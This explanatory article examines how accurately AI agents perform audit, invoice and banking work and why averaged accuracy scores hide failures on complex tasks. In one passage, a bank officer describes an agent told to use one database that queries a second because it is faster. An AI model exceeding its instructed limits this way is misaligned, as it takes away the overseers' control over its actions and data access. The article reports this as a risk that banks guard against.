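# Reliability of AI agents in auditing and finance when tasks vary and correct answers are unclear

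## What AI agents do in audit and finance, and how their work is checked

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools like file search, databases or payment software. Finance departments, auditors and banks have begun to give agents work that their staff used to do by hand, such as matching supplier invoices to orders, checking the entries in a company's accounts against documents, and drafting the file a bank uses to decide on a loan. These organisations answer to regulators and to everyone who relies on their figures, so they need to know how often agents make mistakes and how much each one matters. This is harder to establish than for most software because the tasks differ a good deal and, for much of the work, there is no list of correct answers.

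### From fixed programs to agents

Conventional invoice-reading software follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, such as finding the box labelled "total" and copying the number into a column. Given the same page, it does the same thing every time. An AI agent receives a goal and chooses each step based on the result of the last one. When told to process an invoice, for example, it may look up the purchase order, find that the quantities disagree, search for a delivery note and draft a message to the supplier.

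Stripe's *Minions*, an account of the payments company's coding agents, makes much the same distinction. A workflow runs through a fixed graph of steps, while an agent is a loop in which the language model calls a tool, takes in the result and chooses what to do next. Real systems often mix the two. Stripe's design alternates free agent work with steps that run ordinary code without calling a model, which gives the agent slightly fewer chances to make mistakes.

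An agent also differs from a chatbot in that it can change things outside the conversation, for instance by writing to a file or calling another system, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. An agent with write access may therefore leave a wrong balance in the ledger, whereas a chatbot that gives a wrong balance misinforms only one reader.

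Because an agent chooses its own steps, it can handle documents that no programmer anticipated, but it is also harder to check. People can test each branch of a fixed program, whereas an agent may process the same invoice differently on different days, and an error in an early step can affect every later one. Nimish Panchmatia, chief data and transformation officer at the Singapore bank DBS, gave an example in Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own*. An agent has permission to query two databases but is instructed to use only one for a particular task, and it finds that using both is faster. "The easiest path may not be the right path," Panchmatia said. According to the article, such cases had occurred elsewhere in the industry but not at DBS, which caps the number of steps in any chain of agents and places checks between the stages.

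### Three kinds of work

Before a company pays an invoice, somebody compares it with the purchase order (what the company asked for) and the goods receipt (what arrived). If the company ordered 100 pumps at $400 each and was invoiced for all 100 but received only 90, it owes $36,000 rather than $40,000, and someone has to write to the supplier. ICAEW's *Four AI agent use cases for finance teams* (2026), from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, describes an agent that matches thousands of invoices in this way, sets aside the mismatches and drafts the queries, so that the accountant looks only at the exceptions. Ciaran Cosgrave, who runs a consultancy specialising in agents, estimates that this cuts the work from days to minutes. However, an invoice that the agent wrongly accepts as a match never reaches the accountant. Agents also help with the month-end close, when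 staff complete and check the month's books, for example by alerting them when a regular subscription invoice has failed to arrive.

In an audit, an outside firm must form an opinion on accounts that a company has already prepared. An audit of one client's set of accounts is called an engagement. Auditors rarely look at every transaction. They select some and vouch them, which means going from an amount in the books back to the invoice, shipping document or bank statement that should support it. For each test, they record the procedures performed, the evidence examined and the conclusion in a document called a workpaper.

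Whether a discrepancy matters depends largely on materiality, the size above which a misstatement could change the decisions of people who use the accounts. Auditors set this figure early in the engagement and plan their testing around it, although a small item, such as a hidden payment to a director, can still matter because of what it is. Timing also matters. Cutoff is the question of whether a company has recorded a transaction in the right accounting period. Suppose a company's year ends on 31 December and it pays $80,000 for steel on 20 January. If the steel arrived and became the company's property on 29 December, the debt belongs in the old year's accounts, whatever the date on the supplier's invoice.

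Searching for debts of this kind is a standard audit procedure, and Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) built 120 test cases around it in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*. Each is a bundle of ten related documents for an invented manufacturing company, including payment listings, expense ledgers, invoices, purchase orders, shipping documents, bank statements and contract extracts. To find the errors the researchers planted, an agent has to check arithmetic, compare names and quantities across documents, and work out whether the dates fit the audit period, so it can reach the wrong conclusion even if it copies every field correctly.

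The bank DBS uses a chain of 70 to 80 agents to prepare credit memos, the documents it uses to approve loans to large companies. A relationship manager, the banker who looks after the client, used to spend days on a 120-page annual report, a sustainability report of similar length, the client's financial statements and industry analysis. The agents now combine this material with outside news and internal notes in a set format. Panchmatia told Computer Weekly that the relationship manager still questions the system about its conclusions and asks for supporting evidence before the memo is ready for approval.

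Surveillance software flags unusual trades and transfers, and someone has to decide whether to close each alert or look further. Hsu and colleagues sketch two agents for this work. One closes low-scoring trading alerts itself, with a written reason, and passes on any alert that involves a restricted security or an unknown pattern. The other reviews alerts about possible financial crime in retail accounts and recommends an outcome, which an analyst must approve before the case is closed. Both agents read records and write up their reasoning, but the trading agent may wrongly dismiss an alert without any person seeing the decision.

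### How widely firms use agents

Large financial firms report extensive use of AI, but they count different things. BNY, a bank that safeguards and administers assets for other institutions, had 20,000 employees building agents and more than 125 live uses of AI in December 2025, according to OpenAI (2025), which supplies the bank with models. The number of agents those employees have built may be higher or lower than 20,000. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* reports more than 160 AI solutions in production. BNY also runs over 100 "digital employees", which can be bundles of agents with their own login and email address, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025).

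*Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives the example of a fund manager in Hong Kong who emails BNY overnight New York time about a transfer that has not settled. An agent can read the message, pull the records and draft a reply, which a human manager reviews before it goes out. BNY's open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%, which shows a smaller backlog but not how many of the answers were right.

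DBS announced in August 2026 that it was extending its credit agents to around 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers, after a pilot with 150 staff. The agents perform more than 70 tasks. The bank wants to cut the time staff spend on credit memos and related work by at least 30%, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. PYMNTS's *UBS Employees Run 12,700 AI Agents as Bank Automation Accelerates* (2026) reports that UBS employees were using more than 12,700 personal agents by the time of the bank's third-quarter results.

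Stripe reported in February 2026 that it was merging more than 1,300 software changes a week that were written entirely by agents and reviewed by people. Programming is an easier setting for an agent than accounting. Stripe can run new code against more than three million automated tests, while an auditor who has to judge whether a customer will ever pay a doubtful debt has nothing comparable.

Evidence on smaller companies comes mostly from surveys. In one survey, 86% of chief financial officers (CFOs) said their finance teams had encountered inaccurate or invented data while using AI, according to the Journal of Accountancy's 2026 article *Agentic AI is handling more finance work*. Maximor, which sells AI software to finance departments, sponsored the survey. CFO Dive reports that Wakefield Research polled 100 CFOs at mid-market US companies in late September, apparently of 2025. Their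 companies had annual revenue of between $50 million and $500 million, so the results do not describe large banks or audit firms. Even if the sample were random, with only 100 responses the true share could be anywhere from about 78% to 92%.

The 86% counts every team that had seen bad data at least once, so it isn't an error rate. The question also covered AI in general, so agents may not have caused all of the trouble. Accounting Today's *AI agents managing 25-75% of finance and accounting tasks for many CFOs* reports that 49% had seen bad data once and 38% several times. These appear to be shares of all respondents, since they add up to 86% allowing for rounding. The published results don't show how many outputs the teams handled, how large the errors were or whether anyone caught them in time. The survey supports the more modest conclusion that most of these finance teams had direct experience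 of the problem.

The survey's adoption figures also need care, because two of them seem to conflict. 79% of the CFOs said agents handled at least a quarter of their accounting and finance workload. But 12% said they used no agentic AI, while the workload bands listed by Accounting Today leave only about 1% of respondents with no work handled by agents. Perhaps only users of agents answered the workload question, or perhaps some CFOs counted ordinary automation. A larger survey of 1,279 finance decision-makers, which Forrester ran in early 2026 and published for the payments vendor Airwallex, found that only 11% of core finance workflows ran autonomously with minimal human input. Both results can be true if a person still checks most of what agents produce.

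### What a mistake costs

People also make mistakes in accounts, and the profession's procedures assume they will. One such procedure is to name the person responsible for the audit. In Britain the senior statutory auditor signs the audit report personally, while in the United States the firm signs and names the responsible partner in a public filing. An agent can draft the workpapers but cannot take on that responsibility, so the responsible auditor needs grounds for relying on what it drafts.

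Audit evidence must also be documented, because regulators may inspect the file long after the engagement has ended. Auditing standards call for records that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job could follow. A correct conclusion is therefore inadequate as audit work if the file does not show which documents support it. Banks face comparable demands. Panchmatia described their requirements as far more stringent than those of the travel or retail industries, although Hsu and colleagues point out that US banking agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk in April 2026.

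The size of an agent's errors also matters, not just their number. Suppose an agent posts 10,000 entries in a year for a company whose auditors have set materiality at $1 million. If it gets 200 entries wrong by $20 each, its accuracy is 98% and the accounts are off by at most $4,000. If it gets one entry wrong and puts a $3 million expense in the wrong year, its accuracy is 99.99% but the accounts contain a material misstatement. Some errors are also much harder to undo than others. A bank can correct a draft memo until it approves the loan, but it may not be able to recall a wire transfer or withdraw a report to the authorities.

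### Ground truth, testing and monitoring

An evaluator scores an agent's output by comparing it with ground truth, the answer the evaluator treats as correct. For the total on an invoice, ground truth is the number on the page, and two careful readers will nearly always agree on it. For whether a company has set aside enough for bad debts, the nearest thing to ground truth is an experienced accountant's judgement, and a second accountant may disagree.

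Agents are easier to test before deployment, because the tester can prepare the answers. Boston and colleagues left 20 of their 120 document bundles clean and planted exactly one error in each of the others, so they knew in advance what a competent agent should find. They generated the documents artificially because, they write, the rules of regulated industries do not allow controlled experiments on clients' financial records. Firms also conduct their own reviews before deployment. At BNY, a release board reconsiders AI projects before they go into production.

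Monitoring continues the checking once the agent is doing real work. Unlike in a test with planted errors, the firm often learns the right answer only if someone redoes the task. Hsu and colleagues observe that an agent's risks also shift when a supplier updates the underlying model, when the agent gains new tools or access rights, and when its surroundings change, so a good test result from March may not apply to the system in use by June.

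Aggregate monitoring, the common practice, tracks an average for a running system, such as mean accuracy or error rate, and raises an alert when that average crosses a threshold. Boston and colleagues consider this adequate for narrow tasks, as long as the inputs are similar and the ground truth is reliable. But an audit agent may spend one session on a simple bank reconciliation, comparing the company's record of its cash with the bank's, and the next on a cutoff question that involves a dozen documents. Aggregate monitoring puts both results into the same average.

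## How an average score hides failures when tasks differ

Boston and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold for it to make sense to average scores from different tasks, such as a bank reconciliation and a cutoff question: the tasks are alike, the scoring is dependable, and the right answers are undisputed. They argue that none of these holds for agents in regulated work. The tasks vary, an AI grader (a language model that scores another system's output) may give the same work different marks on different runs, and many outputs rest on professional judgement.

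The first condition is task homogeneity, meaning the tasks are alike in difficulty and in how much harm an error would cause. When tasks differ in either way, the average score can mislead even if the firm has scored every task correctly.

### How the average is built

A stratum is a group of similar tasks that a firm measures separately, such as routine invoices or cutoff tests. To get overall accuracy, multiply each stratum's share of the tasks by the agent's accuracy in that stratum, then add up the results:

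A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here A is overall accuracy, each w is a stratum's share of the tasks, each a is the accuracy in that stratum, and the shares add up to 1. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example with two tasks. The agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task, which makes up three quarters of the work, and 80% of the time on the other. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%, although neither task has a 35% chance of success.

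Suppose a firm's agent handles 1,000 tasks a month. Of these, 900 are routine, such as matching simple invoices, and the agent gets 93% of them right. The other 100 are complex, such as cutoff questions, and it gets 33% right. That makes 837 + 33 = 870 correct results, an average of 87%. Boston and colleagues also use 87% to illustrate how an agent with a respectable average can still fail unpredictably on complex cases, but they don't break the figure down.

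Suppose the agent gets worse at complex work and its accuracy there falls from 33% to 13%. It now fails 87 complex tasks a month instead of 67, but its average accuracy falls only 2 points, to 85%. The firm may not notice even that, because it can't afford to have experts check all 1,000 tasks. If it checks a random 200, the standard error (the typical gap between the sample's result and the true figure) is about 2.4 percentage points, so chance alone could produce a 2-point difference. The sample would contain around 20 complex tasks, of which the agent would get about seven right before the change and three after.

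A group of tasks can't move the average by more than its share of all tasks. If the agent failed every complex task, the firm's average would still be 83.7%, so failures on complex work alone would never trigger an alert set at 80%. A small improvement on routine tasks can also offset a large drop on complex ones. If routine accuracy rose from 93% to 95.2% while complex accuracy fell to 13%, the average would stay at 87%.

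An agent with an average score of 87% could fail predictably on particular tasks, such as complex ones, or it could have an 87% chance of success on every task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases. The difference matters to the firm because it could give the complex tasks to its staff in the first case but would not know which tasks to give them in the second.

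Complex tasks account for an even larger share of the errors when measured by value rather than by count. Suppose each routine task in the invented firm involves £2,000 and each complex task £200,000. The 63 routine errors then affect £126,000 of transactions, while the 67 complex errors affect £13.4 million. The agent correctly handles only £8.27 million of the £21.8 million it processes in a month, so its accuracy by value is about 38%.

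### When the work changes but the agent does not

The average can also fall even when the agent has not got worse. In the weeks after a company's year end, its accountants have more cutoff questions to settle. If complex tasks rise from 10% to 15% of the invented firm's work, the average falls from 87% to 84%, although the agent is as accurate as before on both kinds of task. An alert set at 85% would go off, and the firm might waste time looking for a software fault.

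A better agent can have a lower average than the one it replaced. Suppose the firm installs a new version that is better than the old one at both kinds of work, getting 95% of routine tasks and 40% of complex tasks right. On the old mix of work, it would average 89.5%. But if complex tasks have grown to 20% of the total, its average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%, three points lower than the old version scored on the old mix.

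| Month in the invented firm | Complex share of tasks | Routine accuracy | Complex accuracy | Average | Accuracy by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 93% | 33% | 87% | 38% |
| Agent gets worse at complex work | 10% | 93% | 13% | 85% | 20% |
| More complex work, same agent | 15% | 93% | 33% | 84% | 36% |
| Better agent, much more complex work | 20% | 95% | 40% | 84% | 42% |

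Judged by the average, the month in which the agent deteriorated is the best of the three that follow the starting point.

This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group changes direction when the groups are combined. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) traces the idea to papers by Pearson in 1899 and Yule in 1903, before Simpson described it in 1951. Blyth named it in 1972. The paradox involves no logical contradiction. According to *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025), the problem arises when people misread an average. In the invented firm, the mistake is to treat 84% as a measure of the agent alone, when it also depends on the difficulty of the month's work.

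Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) came across the paradox while testing accounting agents in *APEX-Accounting*. They gave five models spending caps of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task and graded each answer against a rubric, a list of checks the work should meet. Raising the cap raised the scores, most of all for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which met 11.8% of the checks at $1 and 55.2% at $50. Yet under any single cap, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they spent more, because hard tasks take more work and still go badly. Someone who saw only the runs under one cap might conclude that spending more makes an agent less accurate. Benchek and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing results on the same task under different caps, which kept the difficulty constant.

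### Reporting each stratum

The simplest remedy is to report the score for each type of task alongside the average. With a monthly report, the invented firm's managers would see that the agent scored 93% on routine work and 33% on complex work, a difference that the 87% average hides. If the average fell, they could also tell whether the agent had got worse or the mix of tasks had changed.

Benchek and colleagues' results show how much a model's score can vary by type of task. Claude Fable 5 met 59.4% of the checks on reconciliations and 51.0% on schedules and accruals, the supporting calculations for items such as unpaid expenses. GLM-5.2's scores varied much more, from 51.7% on variance analysis (explaining why results differ from a budget or an earlier period) to 31.0% on schedules and accruals. A firm that wanted an agent mainly for accruals would learn little from either model's overall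 score.

A stratum's own score is also an average and can hide differences in the same way. Milletarì and Kundu compared a language model before and after additional training by running both versions repeatedly on simulated business tasks. In banking support, the mean success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the rate for individual tasks rose on 69 of the 104, fell on 28 and stayed the same on 7. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval excluded zero for only 46 of the 97 changes. Still, a firm that relied on one of the 28 tasks would want to test the new version on it before switching.

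Averaging can also hide failures within a single piece of work. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on audit workpapers. The best model met 95.84% of the checks on average but met every check in only 69.17% of attempts.

The firm has to define its strata before it sees the results. Otherwise it could, even unintentionally, draw the boundaries so that the failures fall in a large group and barely affect its score. It also needs a reliable way to sort the tasks. An invoice dated January for steel that arrived in December looks routine until somebody checks the delivery date. If the software files it as routine, an error on it counts against a stratum of 900 tasks rather than one of 100. It is better to sort by facts the firm knows before the agent starts, such as the amount, the document type, the supplier and how close the date is to the period end.

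Estimates for small strata are noisy. With 20 complex tasks in its sample, the invented firm would estimate accuracy on complex tasks with a standard error of about 10 points, more than four times that of the overall average. A subgroup with thirty human respondents cannot support a strong claim in either direction, according to *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on computer-generated survey samples. The firm can check a larger proportion of its complex tasks, but this takes more of its experts' time. Splitting the work into more strata makes the estimates noisier, because each stratum then has fewer tasks.

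Some tasks won't fit any stratum. An agent that normally handles purchase invoices may receive a lease, a credit note in an unfamiliar currency or a settlement agreement. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) cautions that random evaluation rarely detects harms to small or poorly characterised subgroups. If a kind of task comes up once in the invented firm's month, it has a one-in-five chance of being among the 200 that experts check. The firm could put unfamiliar tasks in a separate category and have a person check them all, but this works only if the agent or the sorting software recognises them as unfamiliar.

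### Weighting by value or severity

Another remedy is to weight accuracy by the value of tasks instead of their number. The firm multiplies each stratum's share by the average value of its tasks before combining the results, which gives the 38% above. When accuracy on complex tasks falls to 13%, accuracy by value drops from 38% to about 20%, which is much easier to notice than a fall from 87% to 85%.

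Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, estimate what errors would cost. They note that a pass/fail score treats a missed R$40,000 (Brazilian reais) the same as a missed R$400. They created books and tax filings for fictional Brazilian companies, planted errors in them and had different systems look for the errors. They based the cost of each missed error on statutory fines and, for some types of error, an assumed chance that the tax authority would audit the company. They set the cost of each false alarm at R$250 for the professional's wasted time.

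Theodoro and Theodoro ran rule-based checking software on 60 companies, first alone and then with an agent added. The agent contributed 9 genuine findings and 123 false alarms. Adding it saved an average of R$679 per company, although the uncertainty range included no saving. It raised the cost for 45 of the 54 companies where it made any difference, but a few valuable findings outweighed these many small losses in the average. The result also depended on the assumed cost of a false alarm. With about two false alarms per company, the average saving would disappear if each cost more than about R$581. Theodoro and Theodoro treat these results as exploratory because one of their validity checks failed, but any score of this kind would depend on an assumed price.

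Weighting by value also makes the estimate less precise. In the invented firm, the 100 complex tasks account for 92% of the money, so accuracy by value depends almost entirely on the 20 or so complex tasks in the sample. The standard error of the weighted estimate is around 10 points, compared with 2.4 for the plain average. A transaction's value is also not the same as the harm from getting it wrong. A hidden £5,000 payment may do far more damage than a misspelt supplier name on a £200,000 invoice.

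Grading errors by severity avoids having to price each one. Boston and colleagues adapt four levels from an American military safety standard. Catastrophic failures compromise the whole process and should stop it. Critical failures produce materially wrong results or miss significant findings, and a person must review them before anyone relies on the work. Marginal failures leave the result usable, so periodic sampling is enough. Software can handle negligible failures. Someone still has to assign each error to a level, but this is often easier than agreeing on its cost in pounds.

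The rarest and worst failures may not belong in an average. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in it as a hard constraint, because an agent could behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the other 1%. A finance department can similarly set a minimum result that the agent must meet whatever its average. For instance, a minimum of 80% on complex tasks would have kept the invented firm from giving its agent that work.

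### Comparing agents on the same mix

To find out whether an agent has changed, a firm can hold the mix of tasks constant. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in countries with young and old populations, applying each country's age-specific rates to the same age structure. On the invented firm's new mix, in which 20% of tasks are complex, the old version would score 81% and the new version scores 84%. The fall from 87% to 84% therefore combines a 6-point loss from harder work with a 3-point gain from a better agent. Using the old mix instead gives a 5.5-point loss and a 2.5-point gain. The split depends on which mix the firm uses, but both calculations show that the agent improved.

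The mix of tasks can matter more when neither agent is better at everything. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research*, tested three agents on 62 tasks and scored the quality of their results out of 100. One agent, DSH, averaged 78.4, and another, OpenClaw, averaged 76.0. DSH was ahead on factual retrieval and time-sensitive research, but OpenClaw did slightly better on multi-step analysis and much better on open-ended research, by 78.6 to 70.7. Only six of the 62 tasks were open-ended. If open-ended tasks had made up half of the work and the other three kinds had shared the rest equally, OpenClaw would have led by 76.3 to 74.1. Six tasks are too few to settle which agent is better at open-ended research, but a firm that does a lot of it has reason to run more tests before choosing DSH.

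Tian and colleagues use the same tasks, criteria and weights for every agent, so differences in the test don't distort the ranking. But the test may still not resemble a particular firm's work. Milletarì and Kundu point out that repeating the tasks makes the score on them more precise but cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) suggests letting users of public rankings set their own priorities, so that an audit firm could give more weight to the kinds of task it performs.

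If two agents face the same mix of tasks, the one with higher accuracy in every stratum must also have higher accuracy overall. This isn't guaranteed for some other measures, such as AUROC, which shows how well a score separates two groups. A firm might use a score to flag doubtful answers for its staff to review. The AUROC of that score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one.

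Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, compared 35 scores of this kind on 11,019 answers from four sets of questions. They found 66 comparisons in which one score did better than another on all four sets but worse when the sets were combined in certain proportions. This can happen because combining the sets also means comparing wrong answers from one set with right answers from another. All 66 reversals disappeared once they adjusted the scores to have similar distributions in every set. They don't claim that the proportions behind the reversals are realistic. They recommend fixing the groups before the evaluation and justifying the range of proportions on outside grounds, since picking a convenient range after seeing the results changes the claim.

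A fixed mix also goes out of date. If complex tasks now make up 20% of the invented firm's work, the new version's 89.5% score on the old mix would understate the number of errors reaching the accounts. The firm needs the fixed mix to judge the agent and the current mix to estimate how much its staff will have to correct.

### Where a plain average works

Averages remain popular partly because they take little work to produce. A firm needs only one random sample and one calculation, and it doesn't have to define strata, assign values or sort each task. The overall figure is also more precise than the figure for any small stratum, because it draws on the whole sample.

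This makes an average useful for detecting broad breakdowns. If a supplier updated the underlying model and the invented firm's routine accuracy fell from 93% to 70%, the average would drop from 87% to about 66%. A sample of 200 tasks would almost certainly reveal a change of that size. Separate alerts for each stratum would reveal it too, but they produce more false alarms. A firm that monitors 40 strata, each with a 5% monthly chance of a false alarm, should expect about two a month.

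Averages also suit narrow, high-volume work. Suppose an agent only copies totals from one supplier's standard invoices, all for similar amounts. The tasks are alike, a clerk can check each answer against the page, and mistakes cost about the same. Breaking the results down would add work, and the firm would learn very little from it, at least until the supplier changes its invoice or the agent takes on a new kind of document.

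## Invoice extraction, from reading a field to reaching an accounting conclusion

Most companies receive invoices from many suppliers. They have to pay the right amount to the right supplier and record the cost in the right account and year. Published tests of invoice extraction (reading values from the page into a database) cover only the early part of that work.

### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a company orders 500 storage crates at £12 each, and the supplier emails an invoice for £6,000 plus 20% value added tax (VAT), or £7,200. The agent should turn the email into one complete file for the invoice. It may lose the second page, merge two invoices that arrived in the same attachment, or save the invoice twice because the supplier sent a reminder. The company can often detect a missing page because the remaining lines don't add up to the total. If the agent misses an invoice entirely,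 the company may not find out until the supplier asks for payment.

The agent then decides from the pages whether it has an invoice, a credit note, a delivery note or something else. A credit note reduces what the company owes, so recording one for £500 as an invoice overstates the debt to the supplier by £1,000. The mistake would be obvious to anyone who opened the file, but nobody has a reason to open it. The right label doesn't help if later steps don't use it, as in the system that Boston and colleagues tested, which applied an invoice template to every document.

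To read the invoice, the agent needs the page images and a schema that lists the fields to fill and explains what each one means. It returns values such as the supplier's name, invoice number, date, order number, line items and total. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes four common errors at this step. A model may misread a digit, turning tax of 2.32 into 4.32, copy an address from the wrong line, put the net total in the field for the gross total, or invent a value that isn't on the page.

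Simple arithmetic checks catch many wrong amounts but not wrong dates. An invoice can carry an order date, a dispatch date, a due date and a print date, and all of them look valid. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested on bank cheques and extracted everything that looked like a date, returning 304 correct dates and 686 wrong ones.

Next, the agent compares the invoice with the purchase order and the goods receipt, which accountants call a three-way match. It either passes the invoice or lists the differences. A matching agent in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) also considers earlier invoices for the same order. Most companies allow small differences. With a tolerance of 2%, the crate supplier could overcharge by £120 on every order without anyone noticing. The match also depends on the purchase order and goods receipt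 being correct. If a warehouse worker enters 500 crates when only 450 arrived, the invoice passes and the company overpays.

Those records can change while the agent is working. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a task with six invoices in which a goods receipt is corrected to exclude rejected units, so one invoice no longer matches. The agent has to notice the correction and hold that invoice back. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests invoice screening on 60 invoices. It separately measures the share of faulty invoices that the system flags, because missing a fault is worse than raising a false alarm.

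The agent then codes the invoice. It uses the descriptions and dates to choose a ledger account, a tax code and an accounting period, and produces an entry for the books. If the company will use the crates for years, they may count as equipment, and it spreads their cost over that time, but if it ships them out with its goods, they are an expense now. The entry balances in both cases, so the accounting software accepts it. Only someone who knows what the crates are for, or who notices that an account looks odd against the budget, can spot a wrong choice.

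Approval requires the coded invoice and the company's rules on who may authorise what, and it ends in a yes or a no. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent handling a $45,000 consulting invoice. The agent followed a written procedure that required a procurement review only from $50,000, although the company had since lowered the limit to $25,000. The supplier's record was flagged for procurement review, and the purchase order showed that procurement had yet to approve it, but the agent saw that the amounts matched and continued. It had read every figure correctly, so finding the error required comparing the procedure with the current policy.

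To pay, the agent combines the approved invoice with the supplier's bank details and issues a payment instruction. A wrong account number sends the money to someone else. An agent may also assume that a request has succeeded when it has only been submitted. In *AGIBenchmark*, the first attempt to post an invoice returns the status "submitted", and the agent has to check the ledger to find out whether the entry is there. If it instead wrongly assumes failure and tries again, the company may pay twice. The supplier might not report the extra payment, although it would complain about a missing one.

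Months later, an auditor may vouch the £6,000 entry against the invoice, the order and the receipt to conclude whether it is right. This is easier if the agent stored where on the page it found each value. But *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) points out that either the value or its stored location can be wrong while the other is right, so someone has to check both.

An agent that reads every field correctly still has most of the auditor's task left to do. In *Herculean*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents 67 checks on US company filings in which every figure already carries a machine-readable label, so the agents did not have to read scans. Agents built on the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, got between 15.9% and 46.8% of the checks right, depending on the software around the model.

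### How well language models read invoices

Several research groups without an extraction product of their own have tested language models on invoices. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (Berghaus, Berger and colleagues, 2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, compared eight models. *Invoice Information Extraction* (Yashwant, Paikray and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by employees of the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested LlamaExtract, a commercial product. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Singapore bank OCBC, used invoices from DocILE, a public collection.

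| Study | Invoices | Best score by field | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berghaus and colleagues | 500 synthetic, clean | 96.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Poor scans, stamps and handwriting |
| Berghaus and colleagues | 350 scanned, from tobacco industry archives | 92.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Line items (it covers seven fields) |
| Ji and colleagues | 212 synthetic, in English | 87.1% (Gemini 3 Pro) | Long invoices |
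| Ji and colleagues | 207 synthetic, in Chinese | 78.6% (Gemini 3 Pro) | Long invoices |
| Yashwant and colleagues | 102 scanned and digital, in several languages | 94% (LlamaExtract) | Separate results by language or scan quality |
| Jin and colleagues | 500 real, from DocILE | 53.8% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | Line items and the largest models |

The scores aren't comparable, because the researchers asked for different fields and scored them differently. Jin and colleagues asked two smaller models for 19 kinds of field, including full postal addresses, and counted a name or address as right only if all its letters and digits matched. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older model, got about 73% of fields right on a small sample from the same collection. Ji and colleagues use F1, which falls when values are wrong or missing.

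The software around the model also affects accuracy. When Berghaus and colleagues converted the scanned invoices to text before giving them to the models, the best score fell from 92.7% to 64.0%. They also caution that the models may have seen these public invoices in training, which would inflate the scores. But most of the models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones probably read invoices more accurately.

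None of these studies reports the share of invoices on which every field was right. They also supply no purchase order, goods receipt or ledger, so a perfect score would show only that the fields were read correctly.

### From fields to whole invoices

A clerk who has to correct one field must still open the invoice, so the saving in labour depends on how many invoices need no correction at all. If an invoice has n fields, the agent reads each correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, then the chance that the whole invoice is right is:

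P = pⁿ

With 15 fields per invoice and 98% accuracy per field, about 74% of invoices are fully correct. At 99.5% accuracy per field, about 93% are. A company that receives 1,000 invoices a month would have about 261 with at least one error in the first case and about 72 in the second. To get 99% of its invoices fully correct, it would need about 99.93% accuracy per field.

Line items make this much harder. An invoice with 20 lines and four values on each has 80 more fields, and at 98% accuracy per field only about 15% of such invoices would be free of errors. Some of those errors would be harmless, such as a misspelt street name, so many companies don't need every field to be correct. They could count only errors in the fields that affect payment or the accounts.

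The formula also assumes that errors in different fields are independent. In practice errors cluster, so the same field accuracy can leave very different numbers of invoices fully correct. With 1,000 invoices of 15 fields each, 98% field accuracy means 300 wrong fields. The share of fully correct invoices is 70% if each error is on a different invoice, and 98% if all the errors are on the same 20 invoices.

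In *ExtractBench Pro*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measure both accuracy on individual values and the share of documents an agent gets completely right, which few studies do. They work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaExtract, one of the products ranked in the benchmark. They made the 100 synthetic documents deliberately hard, so the results don't describe ordinary invoices. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-6 Astra averaged 96.3% on individual values and got 59 documents completely right. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5.5 had a lower average, 93.1%, but got 61 documents completely right.

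The results also show that errors cluster strongly within documents. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.7% on the 25 documents with charts and maps, which averaged 54 values each. If errors were independent, a document of that length would have about a 5% chance of being perfect, but 16 of the 25 were perfect.

### Why errors repeat

A supplier normally uses one layout for all its invoices. If the crate supplier prints the dispatch date where most companies print the invoice date, an agent may make the same mistake on every invoice, so three hundred wrong dates could have a single cause.

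*Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) tested how layout affects extraction, using 2,400 synthetic Spanish electricity bills, 400 in each of six layouts. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was given no examples, 86.9% of the values it returned were correct for one layout and 77.7% for another. The first layout had clear tables that stayed readable when converted to text, but the conversion garbled the second layout's dense columns. A second model, Mistral-small, also did best on the first layout and worst on the second.

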